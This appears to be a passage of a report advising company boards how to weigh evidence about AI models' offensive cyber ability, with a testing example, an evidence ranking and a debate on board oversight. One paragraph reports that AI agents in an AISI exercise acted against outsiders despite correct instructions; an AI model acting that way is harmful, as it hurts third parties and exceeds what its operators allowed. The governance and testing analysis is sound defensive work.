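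| Premise | Evidence, and who can supply it | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| The model can carry out the attack in question | Developer's or evaluator's results for that kind of attack, without help that attackers lack | The model succeeded only with source code or access that an attacker wouldn't have |
| The company has the weakness that the model exploited | An inventory or scan by security staff, with a sample check by internal audit | The vulnerable system is absent or unreachable |
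| Current controls fail, and the purchase would make them fail less | Attacks before and after a trial of the product, by testers whom the vendor doesn't pay | The same success rate with and without it |
| Attackers can use such a model now or soon, and the weakness remains | Threat reports from government agencies and a recent scan | The company has already fixed the weakness |
| The present risk is unacceptable, and this is the best way to reduce it | Loss estimates from finance staff, and costed alternatives from management | A cheaper measure that achieves as much |

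At a hypothetical manufacturer, the CISO reads about Astra and asks for £2 million a year to fund three measures. The audit committee pays outside testers to run an agent against a copy of the company's network 20 times at each stage.

| Stage | Added cost per year | Runs that reached the design files |
|---|---|---|
| Before any change | none | 12 of 20 |
| After closing exposed systems and old accounts | £0.15 million | 5 of 20 |
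| After adding overnight monitoring | £0.6 million | 2 of 20 |
| After adding an AI-run defence product, on trial | £1.25 million | 2 of 20 |

The CISO was right that the model could get in and right to ask for money, but the most expensive measure made no visible difference. Twenty runs are too few to show that it is useless, since the exact 95% confidence interval for two successes in 20 is about 1% to 32%. The board could fund the first two measures now and ask for a longer trial of the third. The order of the measures also affects the result, because the defence product might have stopped some of the runs that the cheaper measures stopped if the manufacturer had tried it first.

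### Which evidence deserves most weight

Evidence about a particular company's defences normally ranks in this order, from weakest to strongest: a vendor's claim, the developer's system card, an independent evaluation of the model, an authorised test on the company's own systems, and repeat testing after fixes. The order is different for claims about the model alone. For example, a company's own twenty runs are weaker evidence of Astra's general ability than Irregular's 226 challenges.

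A vendor's claim at least concerns a product the company might buy, but the vendor chooses which results to publish and may have adjusted the product for the test. If the vendor won't disclose, even in confidence, how many runs it did, which model it used and what the test conditions were, the board can treat its figures as advertising.

A system card has more detail, and the developer has access that nobody else has, but the card is still the developer's account of its own product. OpenAI is unusually frank in its Astra card about a suspect perfect score, yet readers can't learn from the card whether their own company's databases are open to the internet.

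Using an independent evaluator reduces the developer's influence but seldom eliminates it. Irregular works closely with OpenAI, and METR needed OpenAI's approval before it published its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol. A board can still use such work, but it should find out who paid for it, who could block publication and whether the evaluator saw the full records. Even the most independent evaluation tests the model on a network other than the company's own.

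An authorised test is the first kind of evidence that includes the company's actual accounts, suppliers and staff. Its main limit is scope. Managers may exclude a fragile payroll system because a test could break it, but an intruder could still attack it. The test report should state what the testers couldn't touch, what access and information they started with, and whether the defenders knew about the test. A break-in is strong evidence of a weakness, but a failed attempt may only mean that the testers lacked time or skill.

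In AISI's July exercise, AI agents acted against outsiders even in some runs with correct instructions. A company therefore needs technical limits on where an agent can connect, someone monitoring it and a reliable way to stop it before running it on live systems. Testing on a copy of the network is safer, but the copy may lack the forgotten accounts and improvised connections that make the real network vulnerable, and staff may not respond to its alerts as they would to real ones.

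Testing again after fixes is the best evidence that the company has improved. However, repeating the old attack can only show that it no longer works. Testers should also attack the network from scratch, because an agent blocked on one route may find another. A different team can help, since the original testers may keep returning to what they already know. The retest result will also go out of date, as the first did.

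### Whether this is the board's job

There is a reasonable case for leaving all this to management. Directors meet a few times a year and also have to oversee strategy, pay and the accounts. Respondents to the Asia-Pacific survey named lack of time most often as a barrier to good oversight. Expertise doesn't solve the problem. One director, the technology specialist on several boards, told Harvard Business Review (2026) about AI and cyber, "I have a hard time keeping up with it." Directors who argue about token budgets may second-guess a CISO who understands those budgets better. Once directors have chosen the controls themselves, they can no longer judge them independently.

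The objection is right about the technical work, but it doesn't apply to the decision to rely on that work. Directors can ask who ran a test, who paid for it, when it was run and on which systems without knowing how to design one. Management can list the five premises on one page, with the evidence and its date beside each, and internal audit can check a sample of the entries. Even a director with no technical training can then see where evidence is missing. For two of the entries, the board also needs to judge how much loss the company can accept and whether a large budget is worth approving.

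Adding a specialist director would help some boards, but few give it much priority. In PwC's *2026 Annual Corporate Directors Survey* of about 600 US public company directors, 71% said their board needed stronger AI skills. Only 27% rated specialised expertise, such as in cyber or AI, as very important in evaluating their next candidate, compared with 81% for fit with the board's culture. A specialist can also lead the other directors to stop asking questions. An audit committee that lacks the skill can hire an adviser for a few days to read the test reports, as long as the adviser isn't also bidding to fix the problems the reports reveal.
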